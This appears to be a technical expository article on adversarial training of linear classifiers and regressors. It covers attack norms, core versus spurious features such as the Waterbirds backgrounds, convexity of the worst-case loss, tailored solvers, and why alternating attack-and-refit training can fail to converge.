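# How adversarial training changes linear classifiers and their use of spurious features

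## Linear predictors, small perturbations and spurious features

Adversarial training fits a predictive model so that small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs do less damage. It grew out of research on image classifiers, where a change too slight for a person to notice can make an accurate neural network mislabel a photograph. Adversarial training minimises the model's average error after an imagined adversary has changed every input in the most damaging way that a fixed limit allows, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error on the unchanged data.

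Adversarial training also changes which parts of the input a model uses. The model relies less on patterns that the adversary can erase with a small perturbation and more on other patterns. Some of these may be spurious, meaning that they predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Linear models are well suited to studying this effect because the adversary's best perturbation has an exact formula and the coefficients show how much the model relies on each feature.

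### Linear predictors and the margin

A linear predictor takes the features of one example, a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), multiplies each by a coefficient and adds up the results: w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d. The coefficients w are its weights. For a photograph the features might be the brightness values of single pixels, or more digested quantities such as the blueness of the background. A linear classifier turns the sum into one of two labels, y = +1 or y = −1, by taking its sign. With waterbirds as +1 and landbirds as −1, a positive weight on blueness pushes bluer pictures towards "waterbird". (Most classifiers also add a constant to the sum. An adversary who changes x cannot touch it, so the formulas here omit it.)

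The margin of an example is y(w·x). It is positive when the classifier predicts the correct label, and its absolute value is how much w·x must change for the example to reach the decision boundary. The usual training losses decrease or stay constant as the margin grows. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero once the margin reaches 1. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), keeps decreasing but never reaches zero.

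Linear regression uses the same sum to predict a number Y, and its loss is the squared error (Y − w·x)². Regression has no margin, so the adversary increases the loss by pushing the prediction further from Y, on whichever side of Y it already lies. In both classification and regression, the clean predictor is the one that is optimal without an adversary.

### Attack norms, budget and scale

The adversary adds a perturbation δ to x. How large δ is depends on the attack norm, and three are common:

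- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the features. With two features, the perturbations of size at most 1 fill a diamond with its corners on the axes. At a corner, the adversary has spent everything on one feature.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. The permitted perturbations fill a disc, or a ball in three dimensions, and no direction is special.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. The permitted perturbations fill a square with sides parallel to the axes (a cube in three dimensions). At a corner, every feature has moved by the full amount at once.

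The budget ε is the largest perturbation size the adversary may use, and it scales these shapes. The same budget allows more perturbations in some norms than in others. For networks that classify handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used a budget of 0.3 for ℓ∞ and 1.5 for ℓ2.

The size of the perturbation needed to cancel a pattern depends on the norm used to measure it. Suppose a pattern raises each of k features by c. To cancel it, the adversary needs a perturbation of size kc in the ℓ1 norm, c√k in the ℓ2 norm and c in the ℓ∞ norm. For a hundred features raised by 0.1 each, these sizes are 10, 1 and 0.1. Spreading a signal over many features therefore protects it well against an ℓ1 adversary, somewhat against an ℓ2 adversary and not at all against an ℓ∞ adversary.

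The scale of a feature, meaning how large its values are in the units in which the adversary's budget counts, can also greatly affect a robust model without changing a clean predictor's output. Converting bill lengths from centimetres to millimetres, for example, makes their values ten times larger. A clean predictor with no penalty on its weights ends up with a weight one tenth as large and makes the same predictions as before. But an adversary with the same numerical budget can now change the real length by only a tenth as much.

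Adversarial training puts these pieces together as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over w: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(w; x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss the adversary can cause on one example. The average of these maxima over the examples is the worst-case loss, which training tries to minimize by adjusting the weights. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so the usual procedure alternates between searching for a damaging δ and updating the weights against it. For a linear predictor, the inner maximum has a closed form in which the adversary's power depends on w only through its dual norm. Adversaries are usually limited by a norm, but they can also be limited in other ways, such as to rotations or smooth deformations of images.

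### Core and spurious features

A core feature has the same relation to the label in every setting of interest. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change in other settings.

The running example is a set of bird photographs called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) appear on an ocean or a lake and 5% in a forest. The proportions are reversed for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the accuracy of a classifier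 that uses only the background drops from 95% to 50%. Image networks with ordinary training also do much worse on the rare pairings.

A model may predict better by using a spurious feature while the feature's correlation with the label lasts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a regression model's spurious correlations and its loss on test data from the training distribution. Relying on the feature becomes harmful when the setting changes and the correlation no longer holds.

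In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) measure reliance on spurious features by dividing the sum of squared weights on those features by the sum of all squared weights. This spurious share ranges from 0, when a predictor ignores the spurious features, to 1, when it uses only them. Like the weights, the share depends on the features' units, so rescaling a feature changes it even if every prediction stays the same.

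### Robust and non-robust features

The second distinction concerns changes to the input, with the setting held fixed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to agree with the label y. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when the adversary adds to each input the permitted δ that makes y·f(x + δ) smallest. A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition, so it helps on clean data but the adversary can use it to cause errors.

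They proposed that adversarial examples exist largely because data sets are full of such features and ordinary training picks up anything that predicts the label. In their most striking test, they took training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a new class for each at random. They changed each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the new class, then gave it that label. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the original, unaltered test images correctly, against 95.3% for a network trained on the real data. In a harsher version, the new label followed from the old one by a fixed rule, so the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%, over four times the chance rate. What the networks learned from the small perturbations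 therefore carried over to real images.

Later work has narrowed the claim somewhat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these noise-like patterns are real features at all, on the ground that one should then be able to learn good representations from them alone. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting point. Under weak attacks, a sizable share of the successful adversarial examples barely moved the other four. They call these "adversarial bugs": blind spots of one particular network, with no feature of the data behind them. Stronger attacks mostly did manipulate shared features. (Ilyas and colleagues had themselves allowed that non-robust features need not be the only cause.)

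Linear models have a milder version of the same complication. With limited data, a pixel unrelated to the label will correlate with it slightly by chance, and a model trained on unperturbed data will give that pixel some weight. With unlimited data, this source of vulnerability disappears, and only features that actually predict the label keep their weight.

### Four kinds of feature

Whether a feature is core and whether it is robust are separate matters, so all four combinations can occur. For the birds, with an adversary who may change every pixel a little (a small ℓ∞ budget), they might look like this:

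| | Robust | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Core** | The silhouette of the bird, in strong contrast to what surrounds it | Faint barring on the feathers, barely lighter than the plumage around it |
| **Spurious** | Open water or forest filling most of the picture | A faint sensor pattern from a camera that happened to take most of the waterbird pictures |

The rows depend on which settings matter. The background may be perfectly dependable if the classifier will only ever be used on the coast where the pictures come from. The columns depend on the norm and the budget. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a pneumonia-detection network that had learned to recognise a metal token, which technicians at different hospitals placed differently on X-ray images. A small ℓ∞ budget can't erase a high-contrast mark over a few pixels. An ℓ1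 adversary needs a much smaller budget to erase such a mark than to erase an equally strong contrast across a whole background.

### Why causation is a third question

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang describe how machine learning moved away from that meaning. In their first reading of 65 papers, very few used a formal causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, generalised to new data, was one a person would use, or was harmful. Defining a spurious feature by its instability, as in the bird example, belongs to the generalisation view.

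Instability and non-causality often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, tidal range and night brightness both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other. Bell and Wang point out that this relation probably reflects a stable natural phenomenon and that night brightness could predict the tides fairly well. Night brightness is therefore a non-causal feature that may well count as core.

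Conversely, a causal feature can be spurious. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2016) separates features of an object from features of its context and, independently, features that cause the object to be there from features that its presence causes. A car's wheels are part of the object and an effect of its presence. Its shadow is also an effect, but it belongs to the context. Asphalt is context and a cause, since cars go where there are roads, but a classifier that relies on it will miss a car in a meadow. The distinction between object and context is close to the one in *Salient ImageNet* (2021), where core attributes are always part of the object (limbs, for a dog) and spurious ones only tend to appear alongside it.

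Text has the same ambiguity. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts the word "Titanic" in a film review, which is associated with praise only because famous films attract praise, with the word "not", which changes what a sentence means and which even a human reader needs. But in a data set where annotators produced contradictions by negating sentences, "never" and "nothing" also predict contradiction for reasons that will not carry over to other data. Sagawa and colleagues treat negation words as the spurious attribute in that data set.

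Causal direction still matters for linear models because it helps determine the clean predictor. If the core features cause the label and the model receives them without noise, the spurious features add no information about the label. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) considers the reverse case, in which the core feature is a noisy effect of the label, as plumage is an effect of species. The core feature then leaves some uncertainty about the label, which a correlated spurious feature reduces, so the clean predictor should give weight to both.

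### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a small model that makes the difference between a clean and a robust classifier easy to follow. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. All the features are independent given the label.

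When d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the sign of a single weak feature gives the right label about 51.6% of the time. The average of the weak features has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01. Its mean is therefore four standard deviations from zero, and its sign is right more than 99.99% of the time. Under logistic loss, the clean predictor is the log-odds of the label, which puts weight ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 on x₁ and 2η = 0.08 on each weak feature. Together the weak features typically contribute about 32 to the margin, so x₁ rarely affects which label is predicted.

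An ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε = 2η = 0.08 can shift every weak feature by 0.08 against the label. This changes their means from 0.04y to −0.04y, the means for the other class, so the sign of their average now almost always predicts the wrong label. The first feature only shrinks from 1 to 0.92 and keeps its sign.

Adversarial training drops the weak features. An ℓ∞ adversary can reduce the margin by ε|wᵢ| through a feature with weight wᵢ. A weak feature with positive weight adds ηwᵢ to the margin on average, so its net contribution is (η − ε)wᵢ, here −0.04wᵢ. It also adds noise, and because the hinge loss is convex, noise with no average benefit can only raise the expected loss. The best weight is therefore zero. This is already true at ε = η, when the adversary can cancel a weak feature but not reverse it. The first feature adds 0.9w₁ on average (0.95 minus 0.05) and loses 0.08w₁, for a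 net contribution of 0.82w₁. So the robust classifier is the sign of x₁, which is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for support vector machines, where the one trained without an adversary is over 99% accurate without an attack and under 1% accurate with one.

No classifier can avoid the conflict between clean and robust accuracy in this model. Without an attack, when x₁ and the weak features disagree, it is nearly always because x₁ is wrong, which happens in 5% of cases. A classifier must follow the weak features on these inputs to exceed 95% accuracy. An attack makes the 95% of cases in which x₁ is right look exactly the same, so following the weak features there is a mistake. Each percentage point of clean error therefore allows at most 95/5 = 19 points of accuracy under attack. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have no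 more than 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% no more than 76%. This limit depends on the model's data and does not hold in general. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, analyse linear classifiers on data with several blocks of features and find directions that training can defend without reducing accuracy.

The calculation suggests a rule of thumb for ℓ∞ attacks, which is to keep a feature if its average agreement with the label, |E[yxᵢ]|, exceeds ε. Tsipras and colleagues tested the rule with a linear classifier on images of handwritten fives and sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than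 adversarial training did. In their synthetic model, the rule can be applied to each feature separately because the features are independent given the label. When features carry overlapping information about the label, the right weight for one depends on the others.

The result also depends on the norm. Cancelling the weak features takes a perturbation of size 0.04 in the ℓ∞ norm, but 0.04 × √10,000 = 4 in the ℓ2 norm and 400 in the ℓ1 norm. Cancelling x₁ takes a perturbation of size 1 in all three. An ℓ2 adversary limited to perturbations of size 1 could therefore cancel x₁ completely, or it could lower the average of the weak features from 0.04 to 0.03, where its sign is still right 99.9% of the time. Taken together, the weak features are more robust than x₁ against an ℓ2 adversary, even though they are more fragile against an ℓ∞ adversary.

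### The same model with the names changed

In this model, x₁ could represent the background of a bird photo, and the weak features could represent fine details of plumage. (The 95% figure is the same as in Waterbirds.) Adversarial training with the ℓ∞ budget of 0.08 then produces a classifier that uses only the background. Its accuracy is 50% on a test set with balanced backgrounds, where the average of the plumage features would still be almost perfect without an attack. The spurious share is about 12% for the clean predictor and 100% for the robust one.

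If x₁ is instead the bird's silhouette and the weak features are a faint pattern from the camera, the same training on the same numbers takes the spurious share from about 88% to zero. The worst-case loss depends only on the weights, the budget and the training distribution. None of these shows which correlations will hold in another setting, so robustness to small perturbations is not enough to distinguish core features from spurious ones.

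This helps with a disagreement in the literature. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, divide the causes of an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which does not. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability comes from networks' reliance on spurious correlations between style and label. Moayeri and colleagues call such accounts incomplete, because they found that a spurious correlation in the training data can make a model more robust to attack, as long as the correlation also holds in the test data. In their experiments, adversarial training also made image models rely more on backgrounds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that spurious features cause the vulnerability. They add that the spurious features they observed may not be the ones that earlier authors had in mind. The two positions are compatible if one side is describing faint spurious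 patterns and the other large, visible ones. But the claim of Zhang and colleagues fails as a general account of vulnerability, because in the plumage version of the model every feature that the adversary reverses is core.

Whether adversarial training raises or lowers the spurious share also depends on how much the clean predictor relies on spurious features. In the regression model of Moayeri and colleagues, Y is a weighted sum of core features plus noise, and the spurious features add no information once the core features are known. The clean predictor therefore gives them zero weight, and adversarial training can only leave their share at zero or raise it. Other models generate the features from the label, so the clean predictor uses both kinds, and adversarial training can lower the spurious share as well as raise it. In one such model, from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization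 Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), the core features have a hundred times the noise variance of the spurious ones. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find both outcomes for ℓ∞ perturbations, depending on how strong the spurious correlation is and how easily each feature separates the classes.

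A claim about whether adversarial training makes a linear model rely more on spurious features therefore needs to specify which features gain weight, under which attack norm, and compared with which clean predictor.

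## Why the worst-case loss of a linear model is convex

Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training involves solving a maximisation problem for every example at each new value of w. For a linear predictor, a one-line formula gives the solution, and the resulting worst-case loss is convex in w. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Any local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that searches downhill cannot get trapped in a poor solution.

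### How far the adversary can move a prediction

A perturbation δ changes the prediction from w·x to w·x + w·δ, so the adversary affects the loss only through the number w·δ. Hölder's inequality limits that number:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖* ‖δ‖

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the attack norm and ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. For an ℓp attack the dual norm is ℓq, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The product w·δ is the sum of the terms wᵢδᵢ. For an ℓ∞ attack, no |δᵢ| exceeds ‖δ‖∞, so the sum is at most ‖δ‖∞ times |w₁| + … + |w_d|. For an ℓ1 attack, no |wᵢ| exceeds ‖w‖∞, so the sum is at most ‖w‖∞ times |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|. For an ℓ2 attack, w·δ equals ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ, which is at most 1.

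In all three cases some perturbation reaches the limit, so an adversary with budget ε can move w·x by exactly ε‖w‖* and no further. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, give the recipe for any p strictly between 1 and ∞: make δᵢ proportional to sign(wᵢ)|wᵢ|^(q/p). With p = 2 this is just the direction of w. For w = (2, −1) and ε = 0.1 the attacks are:

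| Attack norm | Dual norm of w | Largest shift in w·x | Perturbation that raises w·x the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.3 | (0.1, −0.1) |
| ℓ2 | √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.236 | 0.224 | (0.089, −0.045) |
| ℓ1 | 2, the largest absolute weight | 0.2 | (0.1, 0) |

The ℓ∞ adversary raises w·x by moving every feature by the full budget, up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. The ℓ1 adversary applies the full budget to the feature with the largest absolute weight. To lower w·x, either adversary moves the features in the opposite direction.

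None of these perturbations depends on x. A classifier's adversary tries to lower y(w·x), so the best ℓ∞ attack is −yε sign(w), which is the same for every example of a class. In regression, the direction also depends on whether the prediction is already above or below Y.

### Convexity needs no norm

The problem is convex for a more basic reason than the dual norm. For one example and a fixed perturbation δ, the prediction w·(x + δ) is linear in w. A convex function of a linear function is convex, so the loss at that δ is convex in w.

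Now let the adversary choose. Call the loss at a given perturbation f_δ(w) and the maximum over all permitted perturbations F(w). For any two weight vectors u and v, the midpoint satisfies

f_δ((u + v)/2) ≤ ½f_δ(u) + ½f_δ(v) ≤ ½F(u) + ½F(v)

The left inequality holds because f_δ is convex, and the right one holds because F is at least as large as every f_δ. Both hold for every δ, including the one the adversary picks at the midpoint, for which the left side equals F((u + v)/2). The same argument works for any other point between u and v, so F is convex, and so is its average over the examples.

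The worst-case loss is convex in w whatever the shape of the set of permitted perturbations. The set could be a list of twelve image rotations, or it could differ for every example. The argument requires only a predictor that is linear in its weights and a loss that is convex in the prediction, such as the hinge, logistic or squared loss.

### What the norm adds

When a norm limits the attack, F has a formula, so training no longer has to search for δ. The adversary can place the prediction anywhere between w·x − ε‖w‖* and w·x + ε‖w‖*, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. For any convex loss, the inner maximum is therefore the larger of the losses at the two ends, as Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) state in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*.

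In classification, a loss h that never increases with the margin is largest at the low end of the margin, so the inner maximum is

h(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖*)

In regression with squared error, the adversary pushes the prediction away from Y, which gives

(|Y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)²

Take w = (2, −1) again, with x = (0.8, 0.4), so that w·x = 1.2. If the label is +1, the hinge loss without an attack is zero because the margin is above 1. With ε = 0.1, an ℓ∞ adversary lowers the margin to 0.9 and raises the loss to 0.1. An ℓ2 adversary raises the loss to about 0.024, and an ℓ1 adversary leaves it at zero because it can only lower the margin to 1. If the task is regression with target Y = 2, the squared error is 0.64 without an attack, 1.21 under the ℓ∞ attack, 1.05 under the ℓ2 attack and 1 under the ℓ1 attack.

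Both formulas behave like penalties on large weights. The ℓ∞ version resembles the standard method called lasso, and the ℓ2 version resembles ridge regression. But here the penalty is inside the loss, so its effect varies by example. A larger ‖w‖* doesn't increase the hinge loss on an example where that loss stays at zero even under attack, while in regression it increases the loss more on examples with large errors.

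### Averaging over Gaussian data

The formulas so far hold for one example at a time. Moayeri and colleagues carry out the average as well, for normally distributed data. In their model X has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and Y = w₀·X + noise, where the noise is independent of X, normal with mean zero, and has variance τ². The clean predictor is w₀. Write σ² for the mean squared error of some other predictor w without an adversary:

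σ² = (w − w₀)ᵀΣ(w − w₀) + τ²

Their Theorem 1 gives the worst-case loss as

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖w‖*)², with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.363

The proof runs as follows.

1. For one example the worst squared error is (|Y − w·X| + ε‖w‖*)². The triangle inequality and Hölder's inequality show that it can't be larger. Some δ makes Hölder's inequality an equality, and either that δ or −δ pushes the prediction away from Y, so the adversary can achieve the bound.
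2. Multiplying out gives (Y − w·X)² + 2ε‖w‖*|Y − w·X| + ε²‖w‖*². Only the error Y − w·X is random, so the average needs just two quantities: the mean of the squared error and the mean of the absolute error.
3. The error equals (w₀ − w)·X + noise. This is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal too, with mean zero and variance σ². (The published proof has a slip here, writing the model's weights w where it means w₀.)
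4. The mean of the squared error is therefore σ². The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), so the mean absolute error is c₁σ.
5. The average is now σ² + 2c₁σε‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*². Splitting σ² into c₁²σ² + c₂σ² completes the square and gives the theorem.

The last step also shows that the loss is convex. Before the regrouping, the middle term is a product of two convex functions, σ and ‖w‖*, and such products need not be convex. The regrouping leaves only squares. The error σ is the Euclidean length of a vector that stacks Σ^½(w − w₀) on top of τ, so it is convex in w. The sum c₁σ + ε‖w‖* is then convex too, and squaring a nonnegative convex function gives another convex function. Since c₂ is positive, the whole expression is convex.

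Convexity already follows from the argument about maxima. The theorem adds a formula that depends on the data only through Σ, w₀ and τ, so one can compute the robust predictor for a given set of correlations without drawing a sample or simulating an attack.

The formula also explains why the robust predictor differs from w₀. Clean error is lowest at w₀, so a small change in the weights raises it in proportion to the square of the change. Shrinking the weights lowers ε‖w‖* in direct proportion to the change, so for a small enough change, this reduction outweighs the increase in clean error. For a single feature with variance 1, w₀ = 1, τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the worst-case loss is 0.899 at the clean weight of 1 and falls to its minimum of 0.787 at a weight of about 0.73. With several features, the robust predictor can also shift weight from one to another, including to features that have zero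 weight in w₀.

Moayeri and colleagues analyse the expected loss rather than the loss on a finite sample. For a finite training set, the loss is the average of the formula from step 1 over the examples, and the data no longer need to be normally distributed.

### Minimising the error rate

The argument for convexity does not apply to the error rate, which is the average of a loss that equals 1 if the classifier gets an example wrong and 0 otherwise. This 0-1 loss is not convex in the prediction. The error rate is not convex in w either, because it always lies between 0 and 1, and a function that is convex over all weight vectors and bounded above must be constant.

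For two Gaussian classes, rescaling w gets around the problem. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, study equally likely classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. Under attack, the classifier is right only if y(w·x) exceeds ε‖w‖*. The margin y(w·x) is normal with mean w·μ and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), so the error rate is

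Q( (w·μ − ε‖w‖*) / √(wᵀΣw) )

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Minimising the error means making the ratio inside Q as large as possible. Doubling w doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the length of w is irrelevant and one may fix it at will. The convenient choice is to

maximise w·μ − ε‖w‖* subject to √(wᵀΣw) ≤ 1

The objective is a linear function minus a norm, hence concave, and the permitted weight vectors form an ellipsoid, which is a convex set. This is a convex programme. (Requiring the standard deviation to equal 1 would leave only the surface of the ellipsoid, which isn't convex. The inequality gives the same answer whenever some w makes the objective positive, because scaling that w up improves the objective until the limit binds.)

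Bhagoji and colleagues also solve the problem from the adversary's side. The adversary can erase a part z of μ, of size at most ε, and chooses z to make the remainder as short as possible relative to the noise. If that length is α, the lowest achievable error rate is Q(α). This programme is also convex, and its optimum matches that of the classifier's programme, which proves that no classifier, linear or not, can beat the best linear one on these data.

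*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that, for Gaussian classes, minimising any of several convex losses gives the same classifier as minimising the worst-case error rate. This holds for a loss such as the logistic, which always falls as the margin grows, because among weight vectors that give the margin the same standard deviation, the one with the highest mean margin under attack has both the lowest expected loss and the lowest error rate.

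### Solvers that use the closed form

A convex problem can still be slow to solve. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) described the optimisation as "still quite inefficient" and called for solvers tailored to it. Ribeiro and colleagues later developed one family of solvers for classification and another for regression.

In classification, the difficulty is that a dual norm has kinks. The ℓ1 norm, for instance, has one wherever a weight is zero, and gradient methods make slow progress on functions with kinks. Ribeiro and colleagues add one extra variable t, which stands in for the size of the adversary's shift, and solve

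minimise the average of h(y(w·x) − ρt) subject to ρt ≥ ε‖w‖*

where ρ is a positive constant that sets the scale of t. If h is smooth, the objective is smooth in w and t together, and the kinks remain only in the constraint. The algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. For an ℓ2 attack, that move has an explicit formula. For an ℓ∞ attack it requires little more than sorting the weights by size.

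Smoothing the function improves the guaranteed speed of convergence. After k steps on the function with kinks, the remaining gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. On the smooth version it shrinks like 1/k, or like 1/k² with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. Ignoring constants, reducing the gap to one ten-thousandth takes a hundred million steps at the 1/√k rate, ten thousand at 1/k and a hundred at 1/k².

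The regression solver removes the sum inside the square. For positive numbers a₁, …, a_m,

(a₁ + … + a_m)² = the minimum of a₁²/η₁ + … + a_m²/η_m

over positive η's that add up to 1. The minimum occurs when each η is the matching a's share of the total. With a = (3, 1), the shares are ¾ and ¼, and 9/¾ + 1/¼ = 16 = (3 + 1)². For an ℓ∞ attack, the a's are the absolute error |Y − w·x| and the terms ε|w₁|, …, ε|w_d|. Once the η's are fixed, the loss contains only squared errors and squared weights. That is a weighted ridge regression, whose solution has an explicit formula. The algorithm solves for w, updates the η's, and repeats. Both steps lower the same function, which is convex in w and the η's jointly, so the alternation converges. In practice a tiny constant prevents division by zero when an error or a weight vanishes.

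The motivating example is a data set of 504 wheat lines with 55,067 genetic features, from which the model predicts a trait of the plant. The tailored solver converged in under five minutes, while CVXPY, a general-purpose package for convex problems, had not converged after a day. The difference was smaller in a runtime comparison with 30,000 features. The tailored solver took 41.9 seconds, while CVXPY took 164.6 seconds with its default solver and 100.3 with the commercial solver MOSEK. The tailored solver is faster partly because CVXPY rewrites the task as a problem whose size grows with the number of features plus the number of examples. The ridge step can work mainly in whichever of those two dimensions is smaller, which is 504 for the wheat data.

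The closed form alone doesn't explain this speed. In one test, plain gradient descent on the same regression formula came within about 10⁻⁶ of the optimum in 10,000 iterations, while the reweighted method came within 10⁻¹⁰ in 100. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the reweighted method for the adversarial regressions in its algorithm.

### When alternating attack and refitting fails

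Convexity guarantees that a good solution exists and that suitable algorithms find it, but some plausible training procedures can still fail. One natural procedure alternates between computing the best attack on the current classifier and completely refitting the classifier to the attacked data. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this procedure may never converge, even for a linear classifier.

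Their data model generalises that of Tsipras and colleagues. Given the label y, the features are independent and feature i has mean yμᵢ. An ℓ∞ adversary can change each feature by at most ε. The classifier minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. Feature i counts as non-robust if |μᵢ| is at most ε.

Suppose a feature has μᵢ = 0.01, the budget is 0.02, and the current weight is positive. The attack moves the feature's mean from 0.01y to −0.01y. On the attacked data the feature points to the wrong class, so refitting gives it a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the adversary pushes the other way, the mean becomes 0.03y, and the next refit turns the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that such weights never keep the same sign from one round to the next. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty, the classifier also keeps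 a substantial part of its weight on them in every round, so the weights do not converge.

This doesn't contradict the convexity of the worst-case loss, because refitting minimises a different function, the loss with the attack frozen. This loss is never higher than the worst-case loss, and the two are equal only at weights for which the frozen attack is still the best one, including the weights it was computed for. Unless the worst-case loss has a kink at those weights, the two functions have the same slope there, so a short step downhill on one goes downhill on the other. A complete refit goes all the way to the minimum of the frozen-attack loss, where the adversary would have switched to another attack.

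Substituting the closed form avoids the problem. Balcan and colleagues prove that minimising the worst-case loss directly gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. They tested both procedures on synthetic data with one feature that predicts the label correctly 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features, using the means and budget above. Alternating produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack, while minimising the closed form gave 70% on both. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.25, the closed form reached roughly 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, compared with 20% for alternating.

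They also varied how many gradient steps the classifier takes before the adversary moves again. With one step per round, the two procedures performed similarly, which surprised them. With two steps, the alternating procedure lost about ten points of accuracy under attack, and with three it lost almost twenty. The one-step result follows from a property of dual norms, which *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) proves in general form: the slopes of ‖w‖* are exactly the perturbations of size 1 that raise w·x the most. A gradient step on freshly attacked data is therefore the same calculation as a gradient step on the closed form. Neural networks are usually trained with a new attack before each update, which is closer to this one-step version than to complete refitting, so the non-convergence theorem does not directly apply to them.

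Even gradient descent on the worst-case loss can approach the best direction very slowly. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) gives an example with two points, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both labelled +1, and an ℓ∞ budget of ¼. The attack moves them to (¼, 0) and (¼, ¼). The best direction uses only the first feature, and gradient descent eventually converges to it. But each step also adds a little weight to the second feature, because of the second point. After t steps, the distance between the current direction and the best one is roughly ln ln t / ln t, which is 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.12 after a trillion. If the second feature were spurious, its share of the squared weights would be nearly 4% after a million steps, although the limit is zero. A spurious share measured after training can therefore depend partly on when training stopped.

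### Why the argument stops at linear models

A neural network is not linear in its weights, so its loss is generally not convex even without an adversary. For example, suppose a network with two weights in sequence predicts u·v·x, the only training example has x = 1 and Y = 1, and the budget ε is below 1. The worst-case squared error is ε² at u = v = 1 and at u = v = −1, but it is 1 halfway between them, at u = v = 0. This loss is not convex, because a convex function cannot be higher at a midpoint than at both endpoints.

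Most networks are also nonlinear in x, so the dual norm no longer gives the inner maximum. A common attack, the fast gradient sign method, replaces the network with a linear approximation around x and applies the ℓ∞ attack to that. This finds the worst perturbation for a linear model, where the approximation is exact, but may miss it for other networks. When it does, training minimises a loss that is lower than the true worst-case loss.

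Kernel machines, which lie in between, predict with a weighted sum of fixed nonlinear functions of x, so they are linear in the weights but not in the input. Their worst-case loss is still convex, by the same argument about maxima, but there is no closed form to replace the search for δ. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) therefore trains on an upper bound of the worst-case loss. That bound can be non-convex, so the paper also assumes a limit on how steep the loss can be to obtain a convex approximation that can be solved efficiently.

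## How each attack norm redistributes a classifier's weights

When both classes are Gaussian, the convex problem behind adversarial training has an explicit solution for the robust weights. This solution shows which features an attack makes the classifier give up and which ones replace them. These features differ between ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

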